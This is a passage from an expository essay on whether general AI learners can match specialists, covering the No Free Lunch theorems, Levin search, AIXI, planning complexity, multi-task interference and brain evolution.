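Here $f$ is a problem, which gives every candidate a value, $m$ is the number of different candidates tried, and $d_m^y$ is the list of their values. Over all possible problems, both methods produce any given list equally often, so no score based on those values can distinguish the two methods. For example, over all possible landscapes, a climber who looks for a summit by always walking uphill does no better than one who always walks downhill.

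### A world of coin flips

The climbers' tie seems absurd because real landscapes have slopes, while most of the landscapes in the sum don't. When every possible landscape counts equally, the height of one spot gives no information about the height of the next, and a peak can stand beside a pit. Giving the eight berry cases equal weight is likewise the same as tossing a separate coin for each berry. Two tosses give no information about a third, so no learner does better than another on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, quote an earlier analysis that calls this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible".

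Different weights break the tie. Suppose berries that grow in the same wood tend to be alike, so "all edible" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six cases have 1/12 each. A learner's chance of being right is then:

$$\text{success}(A) = \sum_f P(f)\, s_A(f)$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability of case $f$, and $s_A(f)$ is 1 if the learner guesses right in that case and 0 if it doesn't. The copier is right in both of the uniform cases and two of the others, so its chance is 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12, or two in three. The contrarian's is one in three. All the facts about the world are in $P$ and all the facts about the learner are in $s_A$. Wolpert and Macready describe a successful method as one that is "aligned" with the problems it meets.

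Wolpert considers the common reply to the theorems, that the real world is not uniform, worthless on its own, because unequal weights can just as easily favour the wrong learner. If the two probabilities of 1/4 belonged to the cases where A and B are alike and C is different, the contrarian would be right two times in three. He and Macready also proved that averaging over all possible weightings restores the tie. So somebody has to know roughly what structure the world has, not just that it has some, and the method has to reflect that structure.

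Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that averaging equally over all weightings repeats the original assumption one level up, and nobody has defended it there either. They also doubt that it makes sense to speak of the universe drawing learning problems from a distribution. In their view, Wolpert has to justify the uniform average before anyone has to refute it. They are right about this, so the theorems give no reason to think that all learners are equally good in practice. But Wolpert's advice on choosing a method still holds, since the copier is a good choice only if neighbouring berries really are alike.

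Later work established exactly when the search theorem holds. Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems* reproduces the abstracts, including two by Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint. When the problems in a set are equally likely, all search methods perform equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that it contains every reshuffling of each problem's values. The set of maps of real mountains is not closed under permutation, because shuffling the heights on a map of the Alps produces jagged spikes that don't resemble real mountains.

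Igel and Toussaint also proved that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets. With yes-or-no values, 15 of the 255 possible sets of problems are closed when there are three inputs, and 2,047 of roughly $10^{308}$ are closed when there are ten. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, and a weaker argument than the map of the Alps, because it weights every set of problems equally, just as Wolpert's average weights every problem equally.

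### Patterns in real data

The structure that real problems share may be simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* by compressing the labels in real datasets. They trained neural networks to predict the labels, then stored each trained network together with the corrections needed to recover every label. For most of the tables they tried, and for two standard collections of photographs, this took far less space than a plain list of the labels. Such compression would be practically impossible if the labels were random, because at most one random string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

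Convolutional networks are designed for images and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. The researchers then tested them on tables of data about such things as airline delays and clicks, turning each column into a pixel, so that neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical guarantee based only on how simple their solutions were could explain most of their performance.

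Language models also tend to produce simpler sequences, meaning those that a shorter formula can generate. The formula $(2+i) \times i$, for instance, generates 0, 3, 8, 15. In the researchers' tests, the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 would produce a sequence fell exponentially as the sequence's shortest formula got longer. Even untrained GPT-2 models, whose parameters were random, produced simpler sequences than coin tosses would, so part of this tendency comes from how the networks are built.

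A single learner can also adapt to the amount of data. Simple models usually work better on small samples and flexible models on large ones. Goldblum and colleagues combined a small image network with a large one and added a penalty for relying on the large one. The combination did well on both small and large datasets, while each network alone did well on only one.

These experiments are good evidence that one learner can handle many of the tasks people bring to it. But they may make the world look more regular than it is, since people tend to collect and publish data where they expect to find a pattern. Learners can also fail on simple problems. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, fail on some that have a recursive structure.

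Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the No Free Lunch theorems should "play no part" in discussions of what assumptions a learner needs. Wolpert had already replied to similar arguments that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world, so it is consistent with his theorems. His logic is right, but Goldblum and colleagues measured the simplicity of real data rather than just assuming it, and someone choosing a learner for the next dataset can use that result.

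### What survives, and what it proves about specialists

Sterkenburg and Grünwald state a weaker result that does not require averaging over problems. For every learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. In a textbook version they cite, if a learner sees at most half of the possible inputs, then for some labeling of those inputs its expected error is at least a quarter, while another learner makes no mistakes. This other learner may ignore the data and give a fixed answer for each input, which happens to be correct in that situation.

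It follows that every learner has an inductive bias, meaning assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data over others. A general learner is general only over the problems that fit its bias. But the bias need not be fixed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. A hospital and a bank can use the same method with different models. Theory can then show that the method makes good use of whichever model it receives. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) stresses that no model is guaranteed to work in every situation. If a general AI agent chooses the model, its choice will depend on its own bias.

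Goldfeder and colleagues, who want AI research to aim at specialists, argue that No Free Lunch makes any definition of intelligence covering everything computable infeasible. This argument works against the claim that one learner could master every computable task, but not against Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, because their measure gives tasks very unequal weights and does not require an agent to master them all.

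Under the No Free Lunch theorem, one learner could be the best in the world at folding both proteins and laundry. The theorem requires a learner's successes to be offset by failures on other problems, but those failures can all be on patternless problems, which are the vast majority and which nobody wants solved. So it doesn't support their expectation, which is also partly based on it, that an AI asked to do both tasks will not match a protein specialist at proteins. The specialist is under the same constraint, since it also does no better than a coin toss when averaged over all possible problems.

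Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that an agent that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none for each. This is true if it spreads the energy evenly, but it could use half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and so on. It could also wait until a task arrives before preparing for it, and what it learns for one task might help with another. Still, Goldfeder and colleagues are right that resources are limited. The No Free Lunch theorems don't account for this, because they count the guesses a learner gets wrong or the candidates a search tries, but not how much computing goes into each.

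### The price of trying every program

A LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, calls the No Free Lunch theorems uninteresting because people don't need an intelligence that performs well in all environments, only in most. But its author wonders whether a stronger theorem might be true, under which any generalist would be pitifully bad compared with a specialist. The closest known results concern methods with a guarantee for every problem of a certain kind, and some of these methods are extraordinarily slow.

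Keeping many options open can be slow because it takes a huge amount of computing, even when it takes little data. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing the best of 100 million models by testing them all on the same 20,000 examples. They calculate that, with more than 99 percent probability, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the test. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. But someone would first have to train all 100 million models.

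Levin search, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, keeps every option open. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, explains that it runs all possible programs side by side and checks whatever they produce until something is correct. In a simple variant, the first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second step of those that remain, and so on, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Levin's version gives a program of $l$ bits a share of $2^{-l}$ of the computing time. If that program would solve the problem in time $t$, including the time to check the answer, Levin search needs at most:

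$$2^{l} \cdot t$$

Levin search can be used without knowing which program solves a problem quickly, or that such a program exists. But if the shortest such program is 100 bits long, about a dozen characters of text, the search can take $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$, times as long as the program. A problem that the program solves in a millionth of a second could take Levin search 40 million billion years.

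The factor depends on the language the programs are written in. If programmers add an operation that shortens the solution to 30 bits, the factor falls to about a billion. Programs that don't use the operation get slightly longer, because adding it uses up a code that other operations could have used. The new operation gives the search an inductive bias, which makes it faster on problems that fit the bias and slower on others.

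The argument that a general solver can always build the specialists it needs holds only if the solver's knowledge fits the tasks that arise. A guarantee that covers every task is not enough. Levin search, the purest example of such a solver, has that guarantee but is useless for finding all but the shortest programs. The AI agents that built fault-prediction programs within two hours tried a few promising designs, which they could recognize because they had learned a great deal beforehand.

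Hutter found a way to replace Levin's large factor with a small one. His algorithm starts with any correct method for a problem, however slow, and divides the computer's time between three jobs:

- A tenth of the time goes on listing all possible mathematical proofs and picking out those which show that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- Another tenth goes on calculating those time limits for the input at hand.
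- The remaining 80 percent goes on running whichever program has the lowest limit so far.

For every program $p$ that somebody could in principle prove correct, with a provable time limit $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the total time is at most:

$$5\, t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit, which is usually short, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are numbers that don't depend on the input. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two tables of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns takes about $2n^3$ steps, but a cleverer method takes a constant times $n^{2.81}$. Given only the schoolbook method, Hutter's algorithm would find the cleverer one, and on large enough tables it would take only about five times as long as that method.

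"Large enough" means enormous here, because the constant $c_p$ is about $40 \cdot 2^{l+1}$ times the work of checking a proof, where $l$ is the length in bits of the proof that $p$ is correct and fast. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, that is more than $10^{302}$ steps, even without counting the work of checking. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous" and presents the paper partly as a warning about the standard notation for running times, which omits such constants. He adds that the algorithm does not help with poorly specified problems, which would include most of what people ask a general assistant to do.

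### Predictors that cannot be simple

Levin search and Hutter's algorithm are short programs that take an extremely long time to run. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, examined whether a short program could learn everything if it had unlimited time. He studied programs that predict the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones, and counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stops making mistakes on it.

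No predictor can learn every computable sequence, because anyone can turn a predictor against itself. Ask it for its first prediction and write down the opposite. Show it that symbol, ask for the next prediction, and write down the opposite again. The predictor will be wrong every time. A program that writes this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to flip its answers, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. It follows that a predictor $p$ that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must be about that complex itself:

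$$K(p) \geq n - c$$

$K$ is Kolmogorov complexity again, the length of the shortest program, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$.

This lower bound is not very demanding, since a predictor with a complexity of a million bits takes up only 125 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Legg also proved that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first $n$ symbols in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all large $n$.

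But this short predictor is slow. After seeing $n$ symbols, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, so after 50 symbols it may need about $5 \times 10^{30}$ steps to make a prediction. Legg also found that beyond a complexity of very roughly 1,000 bits, predictors this general exist, but no one can prove that any particular program is one of them. He concluded that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

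### An ideal agent with the wrong assumptions

AIXI is Hutter's design for an ideal agent, which must act as well as predict. According to *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, giving simpler ones more initial weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly, though a program could in principle approximate its choices ever more closely. No agent scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

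AIXI would still be a terrible driver, because it would have to learn about roads by driving on them and could crash in the process. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns against getting into a self-driving car that AIXI controls, and points out that many agents do better than AIXI in our particular environment because they start with knowledge of it. But Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

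Experience may not correct AIXI's mistakes, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI's prior, the weights it starts with, depends on which reference computer is used to measure simplicity. Researchers often treat this choice as harmless, since it changes the length of every shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits. That is mostly true for predictors, which, unlike AIXI, see the right answer after each guess.

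Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's prior gives a probability of 99 percent to a world in which doing anything ends its rewards forever. In the other possible world, which has a probability of 1 percent, acting brings a total reward of 1. Doing nothing brings a total of 0.1 in either world. Acting has an expected reward of only 0.01, so the agent does nothing. While idle, it observes the same things in both worlds, so its belief stays at 99 percent and it never finds out whether acting would bring the full reward.

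Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that some priors make AIXI misbehave drastically, even though they cover every computable environment. AIXI explores too little to ever overcome the bias from these priors. Leike and Hutter also showed that AIXI's top score on an intelligence test depends on the reference computer used to define the test. If that computer differs from AIXI's own, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Any computable way of behaving, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable choice of computer.

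These priors are deliberately perverse, and an agent given facts about the real world would probably not have one. But Leike and Hutter's result shows that generality alone cannot replace such preparation. AIXI considers every computable environment and has unlimited computing power, yet whether it behaves sensibly depends on its starting assumptions.

### When planning is hard

Planning is a large part of what people expect from general intelligence, and there is a discouraging theorem about it too. STRIPS is a simple language for describing planning problems. Each problem consists of facts that can be true or false, actions with their conditions and effects, a starting point and a goal. In 1994 the computer scientist Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is, in general, PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for problems of this kind.

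Even a small puzzle can have a very long solution. Thirty switches in a row are all off, and the goal is to have them all on. A switch can be turned on only when every switch to its right is on, and turning it on turns all of those off. Only one move is possible at each point, and reaching the goal takes 1,073,741,823 moves, or 34 years at one move per second.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite Bylander's theorem as a reason to specialize. They accept that planning is often possible in practice, but see no reason why it should take little computation in arbitrary environments. A specialist, they argue, can stick to environments with a convenient structure and avoid the worst cases. The switches, however, would take a specialist just as many moves, because the problem itself requires them. A program that plans delivery routes avoids such cases because they rarely arise in delivery routing, and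 they would be just as rare for a general planner given the same routes. The general planner is at a disadvantage only if it misses a shortcut that the specialist knows, or has to spend time finding it.

A problem's worst case is a poor guide to how hard the problem typically is. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities, is hard in the worst case. Yet Wolpert notes that thousands of person-years of research have presumably produced methods well matched to the tours researchers care about.

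A general planner can still use such methods. It can run ten different planners side by side and stop as soon as one succeeds, which takes at most about ten times as long as running the best one alone. If one of the ten suits most of the tasks that come up, the general planner can give it half the computing time and split the rest equally among the other nine. Those tasks then take twice as long as they would with that planner alone, and the others take at most eighteen times as long as with the best planner for them. Levin search divides its time in the same way, but among all possible programs, so it can take $10^{30}$ times as long as the best program alone.

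## Sharing one system among many tasks

Skills in a neural network can interfere with one another because the network stores everything it has learned in one set of parameters (weights). A general planner that runs ten separate planners side by side avoids this interference but loses time. Researchers call it transfer when learning one task improves performance on another, and negative transfer when it makes performance worse. The same two tasks can show both, even within a single training run.

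### Two tasks and one weight

Suppose a network has one weight, $w$, and has to learn tasks A and B. Each task has a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does it. With invented losses:

$$L_A = (w-3)^2, \qquad L_B = (w-1)^2$$

Training changes $w$ in small steps to lower the loss. It raises $w$ when the gradient (the slope of the loss) is negative and lowers $w$ when the gradient is positive.

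| $w$ | Slope for A | Slope for B | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −2 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | +4 | 0 | 4 |

Between 0 and 1, both slopes are negative, so practice on either task improves both. Large networks benefit from shared representations in the same way. A network that has learned to recognize word meanings for one task can reuse that ability for the next.

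When the weight is between 1 and 3, the gradients conflict because task A pulls the weight up and task B pulls it down. Training on both tasks at once stops at 2, where the gradients cancel and each task has a loss of 1. A network trained on either task alone would reach a loss of 0.

The conflict depends on limited capacity. With a second weight, $v$, the network could use $w+v$ for A and $w-v$ for B. Setting $w$ to 2 and $v$ to 1 brings both losses to 0, provided the network can distinguish the two tasks.

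Forgetting happens when a network trains on tasks one after the other. If the one-weight network trains on A until $w$ is 3 and then only on B, $w$ falls to 1 and the loss on A rises from 0 to 4. This is a worse result than training on both together, and B's loss does not reflect the increase in A's.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite conflicting gradients and competition for capacity as reasons to prefer specialists. But today's networks have billions of weights, so the only way to know how much of the conflict remains is to measure it.

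### Adding languages to one model

Languages provided an early way to measure the effect of sharing one system, because researchers can add them one at a time and test each in the same way. *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019) compared models of the same size trained on between 7 and 100 languages. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 71.8 percent with 7 languages to 67.7 percent with 100. Adding a few languages can help those with little training text, but past some point every language gets worse. The paper called this the "curse of multilinguality". A larger model did as well with 30 languages as the original size had with 7, but the extra capacity was not enough for 100.

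*Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (2022) gave each language its own small module in an otherwise shared model. As the number of languages grew, this model kept its quality, while a fully shared version got worse even with the same number of examples per language.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, put transfer and its opposite into one formula, based on 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters:

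$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss on one language, $K$ is the number of languages, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the amount of training text per language. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data. The positive exponent on $K$ means that the model needs more capacity to handle more languages, while the negative exponent means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because the model also learns from text in the others.

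By this formula, a developer who wants to serve four times as many languages without loss needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text, which together take about 3.8 times the training computation. If all the languages follow the same formula, four separate models, each covering a quarter of the languages, would need four times the parameters, text and training computation. The shared model therefore needs about a third less text and nearly two-thirds less storage than the separate models, but only slightly less training computation, and each answer takes about 1.4 times as much computation. Sharing is the better choice for a developer short of text, but it might not be for one with plenty of text and billions of queries to answer.

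The benefit also depends on which languages are combined. Related languages tend to help each other, especially if they share a script. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, but gained less from them in return. For a developer who needs only one language, Longpre and colleagues found that adapting a multilingual model of 2 billion parameters worked better at first than training from scratch. Training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the language.

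Later results differ on how serious the problem is. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), going from 25 languages to 400 did not harm a 3-billion-parameter model's English, as long as the amount of English text stayed the same. But *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found a large loss in a fixed-size model that turns informal spelling into standard spelling. Average performance per language peaked when the model handled two or three languages and had fallen about 40 percent by twelve, and more data did not prevent the decline.

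*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proved that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 should take no more extra room than going from 10 to 100. But it also measured a loss in real models, so part of the problem is probably how training uses the available capacity.

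### Training on mathematics

Mathematics and conversation have less in common than two languages do. AI companies train models heavily on mathematics because a computer can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how this training affects other abilities. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the same mathematics problems by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was correct.

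| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both methods raised the mathematics score by a similar amount, but reinforcement learning improved the other four abilities in the table, while imitation damaged them all. Whether training on mathematics helps programming therefore depends at least partly on the training method. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 published models and found that the training method predicted transfer better than model size did.

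Some of the damage may be to the form of the model's answers rather than to its knowledge. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell if an answer contains invented facts, so random guessing would score about 50. A score of 2.3 suggests that the model had mostly stopped answering in the expected form. Some of the gains may have a similar cause, since the untrained model's score of 10.0 on CoQA is also suspiciously low. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that imitation first improved reasoning outside the training material and then harmed it, and that reinforcement learning afterwards mainly restored what the model had lost. But even if the model retains the knowledge, that doesn't help a user who gets no usable answer.

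A follow-up from October 2026 makes reinforcement learning look less safe. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's planning score rose from 54.3 to 66.1, but its tool-use score fell from 30.9 to 22.7. On the same tests, Gemma's planning score fell from 69.3 to 65.0 and its tool-use score rose from 43.3 to 52.6. Qwen also got worse at following instructions, whereas Huan and colleagues had measured a slight gain.

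Training on programming improved performance in mathematics in this experiment. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it scored 46.2 on AIME 2024, compared with 33.1 after training on mathematics alone. Its scores for tool use and following instructions fell slightly.

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by treating a model as something that picks a strategy and then carries it out. Under idealized conditions, they prove that reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that the training problems support most and drops the rest. The chance of picking a strategy that works on a new task is then:

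$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{kept and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{kept})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses algebra 50 percent of the time, lists all the cases 30 percent of the time and guesses 20 percent of the time. Training eliminates guessing and keeps the other two strategies in the same proportion. On a new task that only listing cases can solve, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy rises from 30 percent to 30/80, or 37.5 percent. On a task that needs guessing, it falls from 20 percent to zero. Imitation tends to eliminate more strategies, because it reinforces only those in the worked solutions, even if others would also have succeeded.

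Real models narrow much less than this. Over repeated attempts at the same question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 afterwards. It also sometimes used strategies that had not appeared in its earlier attempts. The theory fits the pattern of gains and losses, but developers can't yet use it to predict which abilities will suffer.

### Routing to internal experts

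One way to limit interference is to let different inputs use different weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in r(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the layer, $r(x)$ is the set of experts the router selects, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it. A training example mainly changes the experts that ran, so two tasks that use different experts have fewer opportunities to conflict. The model still has to store all its experts, although each token uses only a few.

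*KALAVAI* (2026) shows how much a system of specialist models depends on its router, which sets how much weight each model gets. The researchers trained copies of one model on different subjects, and each copy got better at its own subject and worse at the others. Weighting all the copies equally produced a system worse than the best single copy. With a trained router, which gave almost no weight to copies outside their subject, the system performed well across all the subjects.

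Goldfeder and colleagues regard the use of routing as an admission that uniform sharing doesn't work, and say that such models do best through "internal specialization". Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, emphasizes that the tasks still share one model, which is a single function from text to predictions. The router's weights are fixed after training, like all the others, and the router receives no label identifying the task.

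A model that routes is a generalist by the usual definition, since its makers trained one system for many tasks. Its experts need not correspond to anything a person would call a task, because the router can choose different ones for two words in the same sentence. The router also has to work out from the input what kind of help is needed, which a specialist never has to do. For example, "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so a model that reads both languages needs context to choose the right meaning, while a model that reads only German does not.

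Routing among many skills lets a system do many kinds of tasks. Whether it also has general intelligence depends on how well its experts and shared layers prepare it for unfamiliar ones.

Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction about folding both proteins and laundry exempts an AI that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing tasks to separate experts. This exception leaves little to dispute in practice. If one system folds proteins as well as a specialist, a laboratory has little reason to mind that it uses separate experts internally.

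### When a generalist matches every specialist

Dalla Riva also proved a theorem about when this is possible. For example, a model might predict text about patients who differ in whether they are allergic to a drug and whether they have insurance. Medical advice depends only on the allergy, and billing only on the insurance. A model that only gives medical advice can ignore insurance, and one that only handles billing can ignore allergies, so each needs to distinguish just two kinds of patient, while a model that does both needs to distinguish four.

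The theorem concerns a model's excess loss, the part of its prediction error that comes from failing to distinguish situations that matter. The rest of the error is unavoidable, because text is never fully predictable. If the same internal distinctions serve all $T$ tasks, and the tasks come up equally often, the excess loss on the mixture is the average of the excess losses on the separate tasks:

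$$\Delta_{\text{mix}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

Because none of the terms can be negative, an average of zero means that every term is zero, so the generalist matches each specialist on that specialist's task. But the medical specialist has a positive excess loss on billing, because it does not distinguish between patients with different bills.

This result depends on several conditions:

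- The number of situations to distinguish is finite, and the model has enough capacity to distinguish all those that matter. A generalist with room for only three kinds of patient would have to merge two and do worse on at least one task.
- The weights stay fixed across tasks. A model that fine-tunes itself separately for each task falls outside the theorem.
- The model makes ideal use of every distinction it has. A real model may recognize an allergy when someone asks about it directly and then overlook it when writing a prescription.
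- The right prediction depends on the text and the situation, but not on which task is under way. If two employers want different answers to an identical question, the text has to reveal which employer is asking.

The theorem also assumes a generalist that has already reached zero excess loss, and Dalla Riva says it doesn't show that ordinary training gets there. It rules out the claim that breadth must always reduce accuracy, but it is compatible with all the drops in accuracy measured in real models. It doesn't account for the computing that a larger generalist uses for each answer.

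### Armstrong's three scores

In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagined a world in which sharing one system among many tasks works badly. In his model, each mind has social, spatial and scientific scores from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three. He chose a product because Wei Dai, another forum member, had argued that a being with a very low score on one scale would lose to a more general one. Armstrong then assumed that the first three minds in the table take equal effort to build.

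| Social, spatial, scientific | Power (product) | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 | 45 | 5 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 | 110 | 5 |
| 21, 21, 5 (two specialists joined) | 2,205 | 47 | 5 |

The most specialized mind is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores favors balance. Perfectly joining a social specialist (100, 5, 5) to a spatial one (5, 100, 5) would give (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposes instead that the two interfere so badly that the combination reaches only (21, 21, 5), which makes it weaker than either specialist alone.

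The result depends mostly on the assumption of equal effort, which gives the specialist 110 points for the same effort as the generalist's 30. If effort were simply the sum of the scores, spreading 110 points evenly would produce a power of about 49,000. Armstrong justifies the assumption by suggesting that social intelligence might be easy to build but delicate, so that adding spatial ability would disrupt it, which is a form of negative transfer. A modest change would reverse the ranking, since a generalist that scored 13.6 on each scale instead of 10 for the same effort would overtake the specialist.

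The result also depends on multiplying the three scores to get power. If power were the lowest of the three scores, the generalist would win by 10 to 5. Even with multiplication, the specialist can't neglect its weak areas altogether, because scores of (100, 3, 3) give a power of only 900. Armstrong concluded that the most effective and dangerous AI might have a "bare minimum" of general intelligence and an overwhelming advantage in one narrow kind.

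His assumption about joining is easier to check against evidence. The combined mind would beat a single specialist unless joining destroyed more than three-quarters of each specialist's strength, leaving it with less than about 22.4 points on each strong scale. Simple methods of joining do sometimes fail badly. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that averaging specialists' weights kept 74 percent of the gain in understanding business material and about a third of the gain in several other areas. On general reasoning, the averaged model did worse than the starting model.

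Better methods have done much more than Armstrong's example suggests is possible. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fused a mathematics specialist and a programming specialist into one model with 7 billion parameters. The fused model kept most of each specialist's gains and was more accurate on average than either. In *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), one model with 9 billion parameters learned from two robotics specialists of the same size, one for tabletop tasks and one for kitchens. It beat the tabletop specialist by 1.9 percentage points and the kitchen specialist by 2.0. Averaging the two specialists' weights instead made control worse.

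Training specialists separately and merging them later can work better than training one model on everything at once. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) compared the two approaches, using 20 billion tokens in total for each, and the model merged from four specialists performed better. The researchers attribute this to the jointly trained model receiving fewer updates on the specialized material that their tests measured, so the result may reflect the mix of data more than any interference between tasks.

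These successes combined closely related models, often copies of one starting model. In the discussion, Armstrong asked how less similar systems, such as a social bot and a stock-market predictor, should work together. Another comment gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's, which means dividing time between courting royalty, inspecting ships and testing the crew. Specialists can advise on each part, but something has to weigh one specialist's advice against another's.

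The strongest objection in the discussion was based on human specialization. People became chemical engineers and programmers long before evolution could have produced a specialized intelligence for either field. The objector asked how humans managed this if building a general intelligence and letting it specialize is not one of the best ways to master a field. Armstrong replied that evolution is a poor guide, that humans score low on any standard not centred on humans, and that "a minimum of understanding and planning" may go a long way. The objector answered that general intelligence shows little sign of diminishing returns in people, up to the level of the mathematician John von Neumann.

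The objection reveals a gap in the model, which assumes that minds keep the scores they start with. A person who starts at (10, 10, 10) can study chemistry for ten years and end up with a much higher scientific score, without anyone building a new mind. But human success in chemistry doesn't show that a general mind would beat a specialist, because evolution never produced a purpose-built chemical engineer for humans to compete with. In chess, humans lose to the specialized systems that engineers have built.

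## What brains and learning cost animals

Animals have had brains for more than 500 million years, yet most learn only moderately well. If general intelligence were always useful, the more intelligent members of every species would have left more offspring, and natural selection should have made nearly all animals highly intelligent by now. According to this argument, the drawbacks of more intelligence must usually have outweighed the benefits, at least for the animals that didn't evolve it.

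*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists three possible reasons why a trait such as learning ability stops improving: selection may not favour more of it, the species may lack the heritable variation that selection needs, or the trait's disadvantages may outweigh its benefits. Without heritable variation, even a very useful trait can fail to evolve.

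Natural selection favours a change only if it helps from the start. A slightly larger brain needs more energy immediately, while some of the benefits, such as language, may require many further changes. Many lineages also lacked the conditions for a large brain. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025) reports that body temperature and offspring size both influence brain size in all groups of vertebrates. Constant warmth probably evolved for other reasons, such as letting mammals stay active at night, and only later made larger brains possible.

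Humans show that rarity can be misleading. For most of their history they were a thinly spread species of large mammal, and the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as big, died out. An observer 100,000 years ago could reasonably have called human intelligence a minor success. More recent vertebrate lineages also tend to have larger brains than the ones they came from, as Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022) note in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*.

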